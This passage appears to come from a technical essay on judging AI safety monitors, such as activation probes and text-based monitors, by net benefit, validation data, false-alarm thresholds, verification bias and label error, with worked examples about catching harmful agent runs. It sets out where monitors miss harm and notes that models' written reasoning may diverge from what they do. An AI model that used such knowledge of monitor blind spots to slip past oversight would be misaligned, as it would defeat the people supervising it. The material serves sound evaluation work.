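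A model can have a good curve on pooled data and still lead to bad decisions in every group. Hoessly invents a population of 50 men and 50 women, with a decision threshold of 50% and a model that gives everyone a risk of 80% or 20%. Both risks are right on average, so overall the model beats treating everyone and treating no one. But only 40% of the men it selects have the event, so men would be better off if doctors treated none of them. Doctors should treat all the women, because 60% of those the model leaves out have the event. An operator with both hacking tests and everyday traffic should draw a curve for each.

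Some papers rescale net benefit so that the better of the two default policies scores 0 and an oracle that knows every outcome scores 1. At 200 reviews per catch, the operator's baseline would score 0.25 and the monitor with the probe 0.40. Better signals could not recover all of the remaining 0.60, because even exact risk estimates do not determine who or what will have the bad outcome. *Interpreting Relative Utility for Probabilistic Predictions* (Hoessly, 2026) shows this with five patients who each have a true risk of 20%. At a threshold of 10%, a model with exact risk estimates treats all five, as the default policy would, and scores 0. The oracle treats only the patient who will fall ill. An AI agent's choices are often partly random, so of two runs that are identical up to a given step, one can end well and the other badly, and no monitor reading them at that step could score 1.

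### Paying for the signal

If one extra catch is worth 200 reviews, the probe's 15 extra catches a month are worth 3,000 reviews. The probe is worth adding only if it costs less than those reviews, and computing its score is usually the smallest part of the cost. Developers also need labelled runs to train and test it, and they need new ones whenever the operator replaces the monitored model. Storage can be expensive too. If a layer has 5,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the activations for a run of 100,000 tokens take up 1 gigabyte, and a month of such runs takes up a petabyte. Storing only the probe's score takes almost no space, but developers would then have to run the saved text through the model again to train a new probe on old runs.

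Suppose that reviewers label 6,000 runs every six months, or 1,000 a month, and that computing and storage cost as much as another 400 reviews a month. If one catch is worth 200 reviews, the total of 1,400 reviews is equivalent to seven catches. Subtracting these lowers the probe's net benefit at the tighter cutoff from 40 to 33, which is still better than the baseline's 25. If one catch is worth only 50 reviews, they are equivalent to 28 catches, which is more than the 15 the probe gains over the baseline. The probe is therefore worth buying only if a catch is worth more than about 93 reviews, even though the gain in prediction did not depend on this exchange rate.

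Vickers and colleagues describe a way to estimate the burden of running a test without adding up its parts. The analyst asks how many cases would be worth testing to find one true case if the test were perfect, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If an operator would score at most 143,000 runs with a perfect probe to find one harmful run, the burden is 1/143,000, or about seven catches per million runs. Less formally, the operator can ask whether each additional catch is worth scoring about 67,000 runs, the number the probe in the example requires.

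### Better prediction and cheaper prediction

So far, the probe has been useful because it caught runs that the baseline missed. It could also be useful as a screen to select which runs go to an expensive monitor. Used this way, it can't catch anything that the expensive monitor would have missed, so the best achievable prediction stays the same or gets slightly worse.

Suppose that the baseline is a large language model, and that reading one run costs a five-hundredth as much as a human review. Reading all million runs then costs as much as 2,000 reviews a month, which is equivalent to ten catches at the exchange rate of 200 reviews per catch. This reduces the baseline's net benefit at the tighter cutoff from 25 catches to 15. Suppose instead that a probe scores every run first and passes only the 50,000 most suspicious to the language model. These include 29 of the 30 harmful runs that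 the baseline would have flagged and 950 of its 1,000 false alarms, so the net benefit before running costs drops slightly, from 25 to 24.25. But the cost of running the language model falls to the equivalent of half a catch. If running the probe costs the equivalent of another seven, the net benefit is 16.75 catches, compared with 15 without the probe.

A developer who tested this probe only for added value would reject it, because the combined system catches one fewer harmful run. Its success as a screen is no evidence that activations reveal anything a good text monitor would miss. To support a claim that the probe makes prediction cheaper, developers need to show that the total cost falls while the net benefit before costs barely changes. Such savings have been measured in some deployed systems. The money saved can also pay for a stronger monitor on the 50,000 remaining runs, which may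 then improve prediction.

### Whether more validation data would pay for itself

All these calculations treat the probe's performance as known, but the operator has estimated it from a limited number of harmful runs and could collect more before deciding. Decision theory separates the decision to adopt from the decision to do more research. For adoption, the best choice is the option with the highest expected net benefit, even if its lead is not statistically significant. Vickers and colleagues compare this to choosing between two bus routes that have averaged 30 and 35 minutes. Someone in a hurry should take the faster one, whatever the p-value. Uncertainty matters when deciding whether to do more research, because the option that looks best may not be the best.

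Value-of-information analysis calculates how much that possibility costs. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

EVPI = E[max(NB₁, NB₂, …)] − max(E[NB₁], E[NB₂], …)

where NB₁, NB₂ and so on are the net benefits of the available policies and E is the average over everything that could be true given the present data. The first term is what someone would get by learning the truth and then choosing, and the second is what they get by choosing now.

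*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) estimates the expected loss from choosing with limited data whether to use a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The researchers tested the model on 500 patients at a risk threshold of 2%, where the benefit of one correct treatment equals the harm of 49 unnecessary ones. Using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692 and treating everyone had 0.0672, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055. They then resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times, and the model had the higher net benefit in 75.9% of the resamples. In the others, they recorded how much better treating everyone would have been. The average over all 10,000, counting zero where the model was better, was 0.0005. Because the United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks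 a year, choosing without better data loses, on average, the equivalent of 400 correct treatments a year, or adds the equivalent of 19,600 unnecessary ones.

The operator can use the same calculation to decide what to measure. Suppose a test has put the probe's gain at 15 catches a month, with a 95% interval from 6 to 24, and running the probe means giving up seven other catches a month. There is only about a 5% chance that the true gain is below seven. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about the gain is 0.09 catches a month, which is worth 18 reviews, so more testing would be a waste. If running the probe meant giving up 14 catches instead, the decision would be close, and the EVPI would be 1.4 catches a month, or about 290 reviews.

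The base rate may matter more than either. Suppose the probe costs as much as seven catches a month are worth, and the operator thinks it equally likely that 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 runs are harmful. At the lower rate there are only ten harmful runs a month and the probe catches 1.5 more of them, which doesn't cover its cost. Averaged over both rates, buying it still has an expected net gain of 1.25 catches a month. An operator who knew the base rate would buy the probe only at the higher rate, for an expected gain of four. Knowing the base rate is therefore worth 2.75 catches, or 550 reviews, a month. The operator can probably estimate it with almost no extra work, since the baseline's alarms at the tighter cutoff should contain about 30 harmful runs a month at the higher rate and three at the lower one.

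No real study gives perfect information, so *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) calculates the value of a study of a given size. A computer draws one possible truth that fits the existing data, simulates a new sample from it, adds that sample to the existing data and picks the policy that now looks best. It then records how well that policy would do under the truth it drew. The study's value is the average of these results over many repetitions, minus the value of choosing now, and it can't exceed the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The operator multiplies the study's value by the number of runs to which the decision will apply and compares the result with the cost of labelling. The number of runs may be small if a new model will replace the current one in six months.

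The resampling method can fail when harm is rare. If a pilot sample contains no harmful runs, no resample will contain any either. "Flag nothing" will score best in every resample, so the calculation will put the value of more data at zero even though the operator knows almost nothing. The 2024 paper also has a version that starts from prior beliefs. Suppose an operator's prior belief about the base rate is as strong as if they had seen one harmful run in 10,000. After 5,000 harmless runs, they would lower their estimate to 1 in 15,000 rather than to zero.

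In an earlier paper, *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021) apply the idea to building a model. They found that a heart attack model built on 1,000 patients gained 0.0006 over treating everyone, while the correct model would have gained 0.0011. They note that the calculation can include a strong predictor that the developers left out because it is hard to measure. The result then combines the loss from the small sample with the loss from omitting the predictor. Two of their cautions apply to AI monitors. Installing a model and later removing it is expensive, which is a reason to wait for better data even when adoption looks best on average. The method also assumes a roughly correct statistical model, so they advise care with black-box machine learning.

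### When nobody knows the exchange rate

There is no agreed figure for how many wasted reviews it is worth to stop an agent from attacking a software project, let alone to prevent something worse, and critics can fairly call the 200 in the example invented. But Vickers and colleagues point out that a 40% risk estimate can't guide a decision if nobody can say whether 40% is high or low. Any operator who sets a cutoff also implicitly decides how many reviews a catch is worth. For example, choosing the baseline's looser cutoff over the tighter one means accepting 300 reviews for each extra catch.

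The practical approach is to agree on a range of plausible rates before looking at the results, then compare the policies across the whole range. If everyone involved values a catch at between 100 and 10,000 reviews, the probe is worth its 1,400 reviews a month at every rate in that range, so they don't need to agree on an exact one. If their range is 20 to 200, whether the probe is worth it depends on the rate, and Vickers and colleagues would call the benefit unproven. They also warn against finding the thresholds at which a model looks best and then recommending those.

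Averaging the curve into a single number still means choosing how much weight each threshold gets. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show that comparing two models by Brier score is equivalent to comparing their rescaled net benefits summed over all thresholds p, with weight p(1 − p). A threshold of 50% counts about 50 times as much as one of 0.5%, although no operator in this position would use a 50% threshold. The log score weights all thresholds equally on that scale, which is one reason it is more sensitive to the low risks that matter here.

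For an extreme harm, the range may lie beyond the end of the table. If a catch is worth a million reviews, "flag everything" nets 99 catches, while the monitor with the probe nets only 75 if the operator keeps its cutoff at a 1% FPR. In that case, the operator should read every run if possible.

### Harms of different sizes

Net benefit gives every caught incident the same weight, whether the agent deleted a test file or stole a customer's passwords. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues make a similar point about doctors who use one risk score both to prescribe statins and to recommend lifestyle changes. The two net benefits are in different units, so adding them is meaningless until someone states how much a correct decision of each kind is worth. If the lifestyle programme does half as much good as statins, its net benefit gets half the weight in the sum.

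Severity weights do the same for an operator. Suppose ten of the 100 harmful runs are severe. At the tighter cutoff, the baseline catches 26 minor and four severe ones, while the monitor with the probe catches 43 minor and two severe ones. If a severe harm counts as 20 minor ones, the baseline scores 26 + 80 = 106 and the other monitor 43 + 40 = 83, so the probe that seemed to add 15 catches makes things worse. The two are equal when a severe harm counts as 8.5 minor ones. The operator therefore doesn't need a precise weight, only a view on whether it is above or below 8.5. (A test set with ten severe runs would leave much more doubt about the catches than about the weight.)

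Weights also change which runs to flag. If catching a minor harm is worth 200 reviews and catching a severe one 4,000, a run is worth reviewing when

200 · P(minor) + 4,000 · P(severe) > P(harmless)

A run with a 0.1% risk of severe harm passes this test and a run with a 0.4% risk of minor harm fails it. A single score for "any harm" would put them in the wrong order, so the monitor needs a separate risk for each level of severity.

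### A fixed number of reviewers

Using an exchange rate means assuming that the operator can always add another review, but many can't in the short term. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints*, use the term "realized net benefit" for the net benefit that remains when capacity is limited, as when a model recommends intensive care for more patients than there are beds.

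Suppose the operator's reviewers can check 1,030 runs a month. If they check the baseline's 10,059 alarms at the looser cutoff in random order, they will find about six harmful runs, and the net benefit at 200 reviews per catch will fall from ten catches to one. If they check the 1,030 highest-scoring runs instead, they will find 30, or about 44 with the probe added. Comparing monitors at an equal review load therefore requires no exchange rate between reviews and catches, only severity weights where the harms differ in size. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares two models of hospital readmission in a similar way. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients under each model, and the model that also used laboratory results predicted many more readmissions and saved more money.

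Capacity is rarely fixed. Singh and colleagues also consider surgical beds that a hospital can convert for patients at very high risk, which recovers some of the lost benefit but makes each false positive more costly. The operator might similarly pay reviewers double for overtime. A catch would then be worth only 100 overtime reviews, so a run would need a risk of about 1% to justify one. The runs between the two cutoffs have a risk of 0.33%, so reviewing them on overtime would not be worthwhile.

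## How much data a rare outcome requires

When harm is rare, developers may have too few harmful cases to tell how much of the harm a monitor detects. They may also have too few independent harmless cases to guarantee that a strict threshold will keep false alarms within the allowed limit. More cases of one kind don't make up for a lack of the other. An operator with a million harmless runs and three harmful ones can control false alarms very precisely and still have almost no idea what share of harmful runs the monitor misses.

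### Comparing two monitors on few harmful cases

In the running example, the baseline catches 60 of 100 harmful runs and the monitor with the probe catches 75. Suppose again that the new monitor gains 20 runs and loses five. The standard exact test for paired results, McNemar's, uses only these 25 disagreements. If the monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction:

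p = 2 · [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] / 2²⁵ = 0.004

Here C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose k disagreements out of 25.

With 20 harmful runs and the same rates, the baseline would catch 12 and the new monitor would catch 15, gaining four runs and losing one. The p-value is then 2 · (1 + 5)/2⁵, or 0.375. Even five gains and no losses would give 0.06, so this test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold with fewer than six disagreements.

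Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious. Its false positive rate was at most 3.7%, below the 5% allowed. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their 9,595 scenarios. The mid-p values for the two examples are 0.0025 and 0.22, so the conclusions stay the same.

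Before collecting data, developers can estimate how many harmful runs they need for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If the new monitor gains a share g of the harmful runs and loses a share l, a standard approximation is

N = (1.96·√(g + l) + 0.84·√(g + l − (g − l)²))² / (g − l)²

| Gained | Lost | Net gain | Harmful runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 15 points | 50 |
| 20% | 5% | 15 points | 85 |
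| 30% | 15% | 15 points | 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | about 470 |

The size of the test set needed depends on how often the monitors disagree as well as on the net gain. A probe that catches very different runs from the baseline may therefore need a larger test set than one that catches the same runs plus a few more. For a 15-point difference, Fagerland and colleagues needed an average of 104 pairs with the mid-p test and 113 with the exact test, but they warn against planning a study from these averages because the number required varies so much.

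### What zero events can show

A monitor that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. If an event has probability u, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − u)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets this equal to 0.05 to get the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 harmless runs, its FPR could still be as high as 1%. The approximation is too rough for a sample of ten, but under the exact formula, a monitor that catches all ten harmful runs in a test could still miss as many as 26% of harmful runs in general.

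The same limit applies to the harm itself. An operator who carefully reviews 1,000 random runs and finds nothing can say only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are harmful, which is 30 times the true rate in the example. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule can therefore overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. The limit also assumes that reviewers would have noticed any harmful run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero.

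### Certifying a threshold

If the threshold is set at the score that 1% of harmless test runs exceed, the true false-alarm rate will be above 1% about half the time, because the test runs are a random sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each with a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate. Only about half of the thresholds set this way had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

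Their solution sets the threshold at one of the highest scores among m held-out harmless cases. Suppose the developers choose the very highest and flag only runs that score above it. Let α be the false-alarm budget, and consider the score that exactly a share α of all harmless runs exceed. The chosen threshold can break the budget only if all m held-out scores fall below that point. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − α)ᵐ. If the developers want this chance to be at most δ, which gives them confidence 1 − δ, they need

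m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, this is 59 harmless cases for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer, no threshold qualifies under this rule, and the only safe policy is to raise no alarms. (One of the four settings in Gao's audit had only 23 and ended up in this position.)

The highest score is a wasteful threshold when more data is available. In general, the developers can use the r-th highest score, which breaks the budget only if fewer than r of the m scores lie above the critical point. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this, and they pick the largest r that keeps it at or below δ. For a 1% budget at 95% confidence:

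| Harmless cases | Threshold | Average true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% |

With 299 cases, the operator uses only a third of the false-alarm budget on average and misses harmful runs that a better-placed threshold would catch.

A weaker guarantee needs less data. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare thresholds that keep the FPR within budget with high probability to thresholds that do so only on average over possible calibration sets. By their formula, 99 harmless cases are enough to meet a 1% budget on average. But an operator sets the threshold from one calibration set, and a threshold set from 99 cases has a 37% chance of a true FPR above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stronger guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences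 and there are enough cases.

None of these minimums depend on how developers trained the score. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) states that controlling false alarms requires no minimum amount of training data. A badly trained monitor can therefore have a valid threshold but still catch almost nothing.

The held-out cases must be independent and come from the same distribution as the traffic in use. Everyday runs are plentiful, so an operator can easily collect 2,995 of them, and an unnoticed harmful run among them would only raise the threshold. Runs are scarce in the unusual settings where false alarms are most likely. AISI's test had 112 runs without an unsanctioned action, which would probably be enough for a 5% budget if they were unrelated. However, they involved only seven models and two simulated networks, so they provide much less information than 112 unrelated runs would.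 The guarantee also covers only the average over all the traffic. If the operator wants a 1% budget for hacking tests and another for everyday use, each needs its own 299 cases.

### Many chances to raise a false alarm

A monitor that scores every step, or every attempt at a task, has many chances to interrupt harmless work. If each of n chances has false-alarm probability p and they are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

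1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step of a harmless task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten steps and 64% over 20. Gao notes that the step-level rate alone doesn't determine the task-level rate. Over ten steps, the task-level rate is still 5% if each task triggers either all of its alarms or none, but it rises to 50% if no task triggers more than one. Two monitors with the same FPR per step can therefore create very different workloads.

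It is better to record the highest score in each harmless run and apply the order-statistic rule to those maximums than to set a stricter threshold for each step. This needs only 299 runs and is valid however the steps within a run are related. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate this way, counting a false alarm whenever any step of a safe output crosses the threshold. With a threshold set per step, a run with 100 independent steps would need a step-level FPR of about 0.01% to keep the run-level FPR within 1%, and certifying that would take about 30,000 independent steps.

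Each maximum must be taken over everything that counts toward the same limit on false alarms. If the operator allows up to ten attempts at a task and wants at most one harmless task in 100 to raise an alarm, the maximum must cover all attempts at that task. If the operator changes the number of attempts allowed, the threshold must be set again.

### Runs that resemble each other

Repeated attempts at a task usually share instructions, tools and often mistakes. If some attempts are in the training set and others are in the test set, a probe can do well by recognising the task. Developers avoid this with a grouped split, which puts all attempts at a task in the same set, whether that set is used for training, threshold-setting or testing. Existing datasets aren't always split this way. Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the official LASR test set also occurred in its training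 set.

Resemblance between runs also makes the test set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the 100 harmful runs come from ten tasks, with ten runs each. The new monitor gains all ten runs of two tasks, loses five runs of a third and changes nothing elsewhere. The totals are still 20 gained and five lost, and a calculation that treats the runs as independent still gives an interval of 6 to 24 percentage points. A cluster bootstrap, which is the earlier paired bootstrap but resamples whole tasks instead of runs, gives an interval from −10 to 45 points, because the evidence comes from only two tasks on which the probe helped and one on which it hurt.

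For planning, developers can multiply the required number of runs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between results within a task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement rises from the earlier 85 harmful runs to about 470. Adding new tasks is therefore usually more useful than repeating old ones.

A cluster may need to be larger than a single task. If twenty tasks are variations on one template, they should be resampled together, and for one dataset Gao resampled whole medical specialties. But the bootstrap is unreliable with only a few clusters, and it fails when every result is the same. If a monitor catches every harmful run in ten tasks, it will do so in every resample, which gives an interval of zero width. Applying the rule for zero events to the ten tasks gives a more realistic estimate, in which the monitor could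 still miss harm in up to 26% of tasks.

### Making scarce harmful cases go further

If reviewers label 10,000 of the operator's runs at random, they should expect to find one harmful run. Their estimate of the monthly total of harmful runs would typically be off by about 100, which is as large as the total itself. Reviewers can reduce this error with stratified sampling, in which they sample each of the baseline's three risk bands at a different rate, then weight every labelled run by the reciprocal of its chance of selection.

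The best allocation of 10,000 labels reduces the typical error modestly, to about 70. It puts about 90% of the labels in the lowest band, because 40 of the 100 harmful runs are scattered there among nearly a million others. Reviewers who want harmful examples for training would do better to label mostly the highest band, which yields 29 per 1,000 reviews, compared with about 0.04 in the lowest. One batch of labels is therefore unlikely to work well for both estimation and training.

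Importance sampling selects each run with a probability that varies continuously with its risk score, and weights the run by the inverse of that probability. A single harmful run that had a very small chance of selection can dominate the estimate, so the operator should set a minimum selection probability.

Training needs fewer harmful cases than testing does, at least on simple tasks. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one to ten positive examples, and compared balanced training sets with sets containing up to 1,750 legitimate emails (for spam) or 340 honest answers (for dishonesty). Most of their probes weighted the two classes equally, so five spam emails counted as much as all 1,750 legitimate ones. The extra negatives helped, presumably by showing the probe how much ordinary text varies.

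The table gives the average improvement from using many negatives, for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC:

| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The benefit in AUROC nearly disappears once there are 50 or more positives. It also did not clearly extend to text messages, where the TPR fell by 0.059 with 50 to 150 positives.

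These tasks are much easier than finding misaligned behaviour. Language models already represent spam well, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly. They could also build balanced test sets, because spam is common. A developer with ten real cases of misalignment could train a probe in the same way but would have too few cases left for a comparable test. If the developer trained the probe on five cases and it caught the other five, it could still miss up to 45% of such cases. Since a few positives may be enough for training, most of the rare cases are better kept for testing.

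Synthetic positives can help with training too. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the average TPR at a 1% FPR by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance got worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical, and the probes had probably begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. For the same reasons, synthetic cases can't replace real ones in a test set, where variations on one incident don't count as separate incidents.

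### When reviewers check only the alarms

An operator who reviews only flagged runs will never find the harmful runs that the monitor missed. In the running example, reviewers at the looser threshold would confirm 60 harmful runs among the baseline's alarms and know of no others, so the TPR would appear to be 100% instead of 60%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

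Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a TPR of 91%, and the FPR was 42%. But the biopsies suggest that about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer (50/75), as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans (5/40). The corrected TPR is therefore 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected FPR is 9%.

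The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged runs as well, as in the earlier estimate of the base rate, but the result then depends on very few cases. If the biopsies had found two cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected TPR would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. The operator's position is worse. With the earlier sample of 20,000 unflagged runs, the estimates would be:

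| Harmful runs found in the sample | Estimated TPR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 38% |

There is about a 45% chance that reviewers find no missed harmful runs. If they find none, the rule of three still allows for up to about 148 unflagged harmful runs, so the TPR could be as low as 29%. To find ten missed runs, reviewers would need to read about 250,000 random runs. Cronin and Vickers reach the same conclusion in simulations of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had their diagnosis checked. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. Checking more patients helped only when it found more missed cases.

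Comparing two monitors is much easier. Any harmful run that only one monitor catches is among that monitor's alarms, so reviewers who check every run flagged by either monitor will find all 20 gained and all five lost, the two counts used in McNemar's test. They will also find that the new monitor catches 75/60, or 1.25 times, as many harmful runs as the baseline. They need the unflagged sample only to estimate the share of all harmful runs that each monitor catches. But if they review only the baseline's alarms, as they may have done before anyone built the probe, they will see the five losses and none of the gains. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes corrections for studies in which several tests determine who gets checked.

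Reviewers should also check flagged and unflagged runs in the same way. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes the test being evaluated look more accurate than it is, for both positive and negative cases. An operator would make this mistake by having experts review flagged runs but only running a quick automated scan on unflagged ones. Checking is even harder in experiments where an alarm stops the run, because nobody sees what the agent would have done.

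### When the labels are wrong

When an outcome is rare, even a low labelling error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. Suppose reviewers read all million runs and wrongly label 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. They will report about 1,100 harmful runs, of which only 100 are real. A perfect monitor that flagged exactly those 100 would appear to have a TPR of 9%. A second reviewer with the same error rate could cut the 1,000 mistakes to about one, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If harmless hacking exercises confuse both reviewers, they will agree on the wrong label.

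Labels that share errors with one of the monitors can also distort a comparison. If a language model labels the runs by reading their transcripts, it will tend to miss the same harm as a text monitor that reads them. When a probe correctly flags a run whose harm they both missed, the evaluation will count the probe's flag as a false alarm and the text monitor's failure to flag the run as correct. It will therefore understate the probe's added value.

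Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, consider what can be done with no reliable labels at all. They treat the true condition as unknown and both tests as imperfect. If the tests' errors are independent, the share of cases in which both are positive is

π · TPR₁ · TPR₂ + (1 − π) · FPR₁ · FPR₂

and similar formulas cover the other three combinations of results. The four shares must add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, namely the base rate and each test's TPR and FPR. Researchers therefore have to bring in outside information about at least two of them. If the tests share errors, there are seven unknowns and the researchers need outside information about at least four.

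Ling and colleagues applied this to latent tuberculosis, which has no definitive test. They asked how much a newer blood test adds to the traditional skin test among healthcare workers in India and Portugal. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that the skin test is negative for 96% to 99% of uninfected people in India but only 55% to 65% in Portugal, where many people had been vaccinated after infancy. They conclude that the blood test's added value depends on the skin test's accuracy and on how common the infection is, so it can differ between populations.

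An operator could try the same approach with a text monitor and a probe, but the two probably make many of the same errors. The outside information would also have to be extremely precise, as it would when working backwards from the share of runs flagged. It would be safer to base the comparison on a small set of runs that experts have labelled carefully, including some that neither monitor flagged.

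## Controlled comparisons of internal signals with text monitors

Some researchers expect a model's internal states to reveal things that its text doesn't, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it goes on to do, and a probe might detect the mismatch. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, call activations a more reliable signal than written reasoning for this reason. Other researchers expect probes and text monitors to make partly different mistakes, so that combining them would be worthwhile even if neither is very good. A third view is that evidence about a model must ultimately rest on what it does. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, apply this view by comparing probes with a monitor based on each model's own refusals.

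Each view has some experimental support. The size of a probe's advantage depends heavily on what it predicts and which text monitor it is compared with.

### Detecting high-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The training texts were synthetic, while the six test collections came from other sources and included medical records and mental health posts. The researchers compared the probes with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted some of these models with a description of the task and fine-tuned others on the same synthetic texts as the probes.

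The best probes had about the same AUROC as fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but at a 1% false positive rate the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language model caught 55%. This comparison was fairly even because all the monitors read the same texts and the researchers tried several prompts for the language models. A further comparison was less even because the researchers added examples from the test collections' own sources to the probe's training data, while the prompted 70-billion-parameter model had no such examples. The probe's AUROC rose above that model's, but the improvement may have more to do with the added examples than with activations.

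McKenzie and colleagues also tested a combination in which the probe scored every text and a language model rescored the uncertain ones. Averaging the two scores on those texts gave better results than either monitor alone with the same amount of compute, even when the language model was a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe. They conclude that the two monitors make different kinds of errors. That is plausible, but averaging any two noisy scores tends to cancel some of their random error. Averaging the probe with a second probe would show how much of the improvement comes from averaging alone.

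### Predicting a reply from the reasoning before it

Chan and colleagues gave harmful requests to open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then either refused or complied. Monitors predicted whether the model would comply, based on the request and the reasoning. One monitor was a probe, a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the reasoning, compressed to 50 numbers. The others included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, a small fine-tuned text classifier called ModernBERT, existing classifiers for harmful text, and seven graduate students.

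The main measure was F1, which combines PPV and TPR:

F1 = 2 · PPV · TPR / (PPV + TPR)

The researchers counted safe replies as the positive class, so F1 here measures how well a monitor finds refusals. For one 7-billion-parameter model on the StrongReject benchmark, the probe scored 69 out of 100. GPT-4.1-nano and the harmful-text classifiers scored about 52, ModernBERT scored 44, and guessing at the base rate scored 27. The probe also beat the students on a smaller test of 60 cases. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

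The probe's advantage is less clear on average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe led by 73 to 59 for the same model, but for two other models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the best harmful-text classifier roughly matched it (53 to 53) or beat it (61 to 54). These classifiers were trained to recognise harmful text, not to forecast a reply, so their usual thresholds probably suited the task badly. Some of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from having a threshold fitted to this task.

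The comparison with GPT-4.1 is fairer, because the researchers put the same 100 labelled examples into GPT-4.1's prompt. It still did worse than the probe. The probe could also predict the reply before the reasoning was complete. Its F1 rose from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it.

A probe that reads the model's state just before a reply may only be detecting the model's decision about that reply. Predicting the decision is useful to an operator who wants to stop a harmful answer early, but it doesn't show that the activations contain a separate, more honest assessment of the request. Mishra and colleagues later tested this distinction, as described below.

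### Sparse autoencoder features against plain probes

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) summarises three earlier comparisons of sparse autoencoder features with raw activations as inputs to probes. Bricken and colleagues (2024) found that the features gave a small improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and Smith and colleagues (2025) found little or no improvement in many settings, unless they used max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the text.

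Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, then ran their own comparison on a version of GPT-4o. Their four tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. They trained a classifier on the 1,000 autoencoder features, out of about 512,000, that best separated the two classes. With max-pooling, this classifier generally did better than a plain probe on the last token, but it did worse on film reviews when training examples were few. For harassment, a classifier with only ten features was competitive when training data was plentiful, and its alarms would be much easier to explain.

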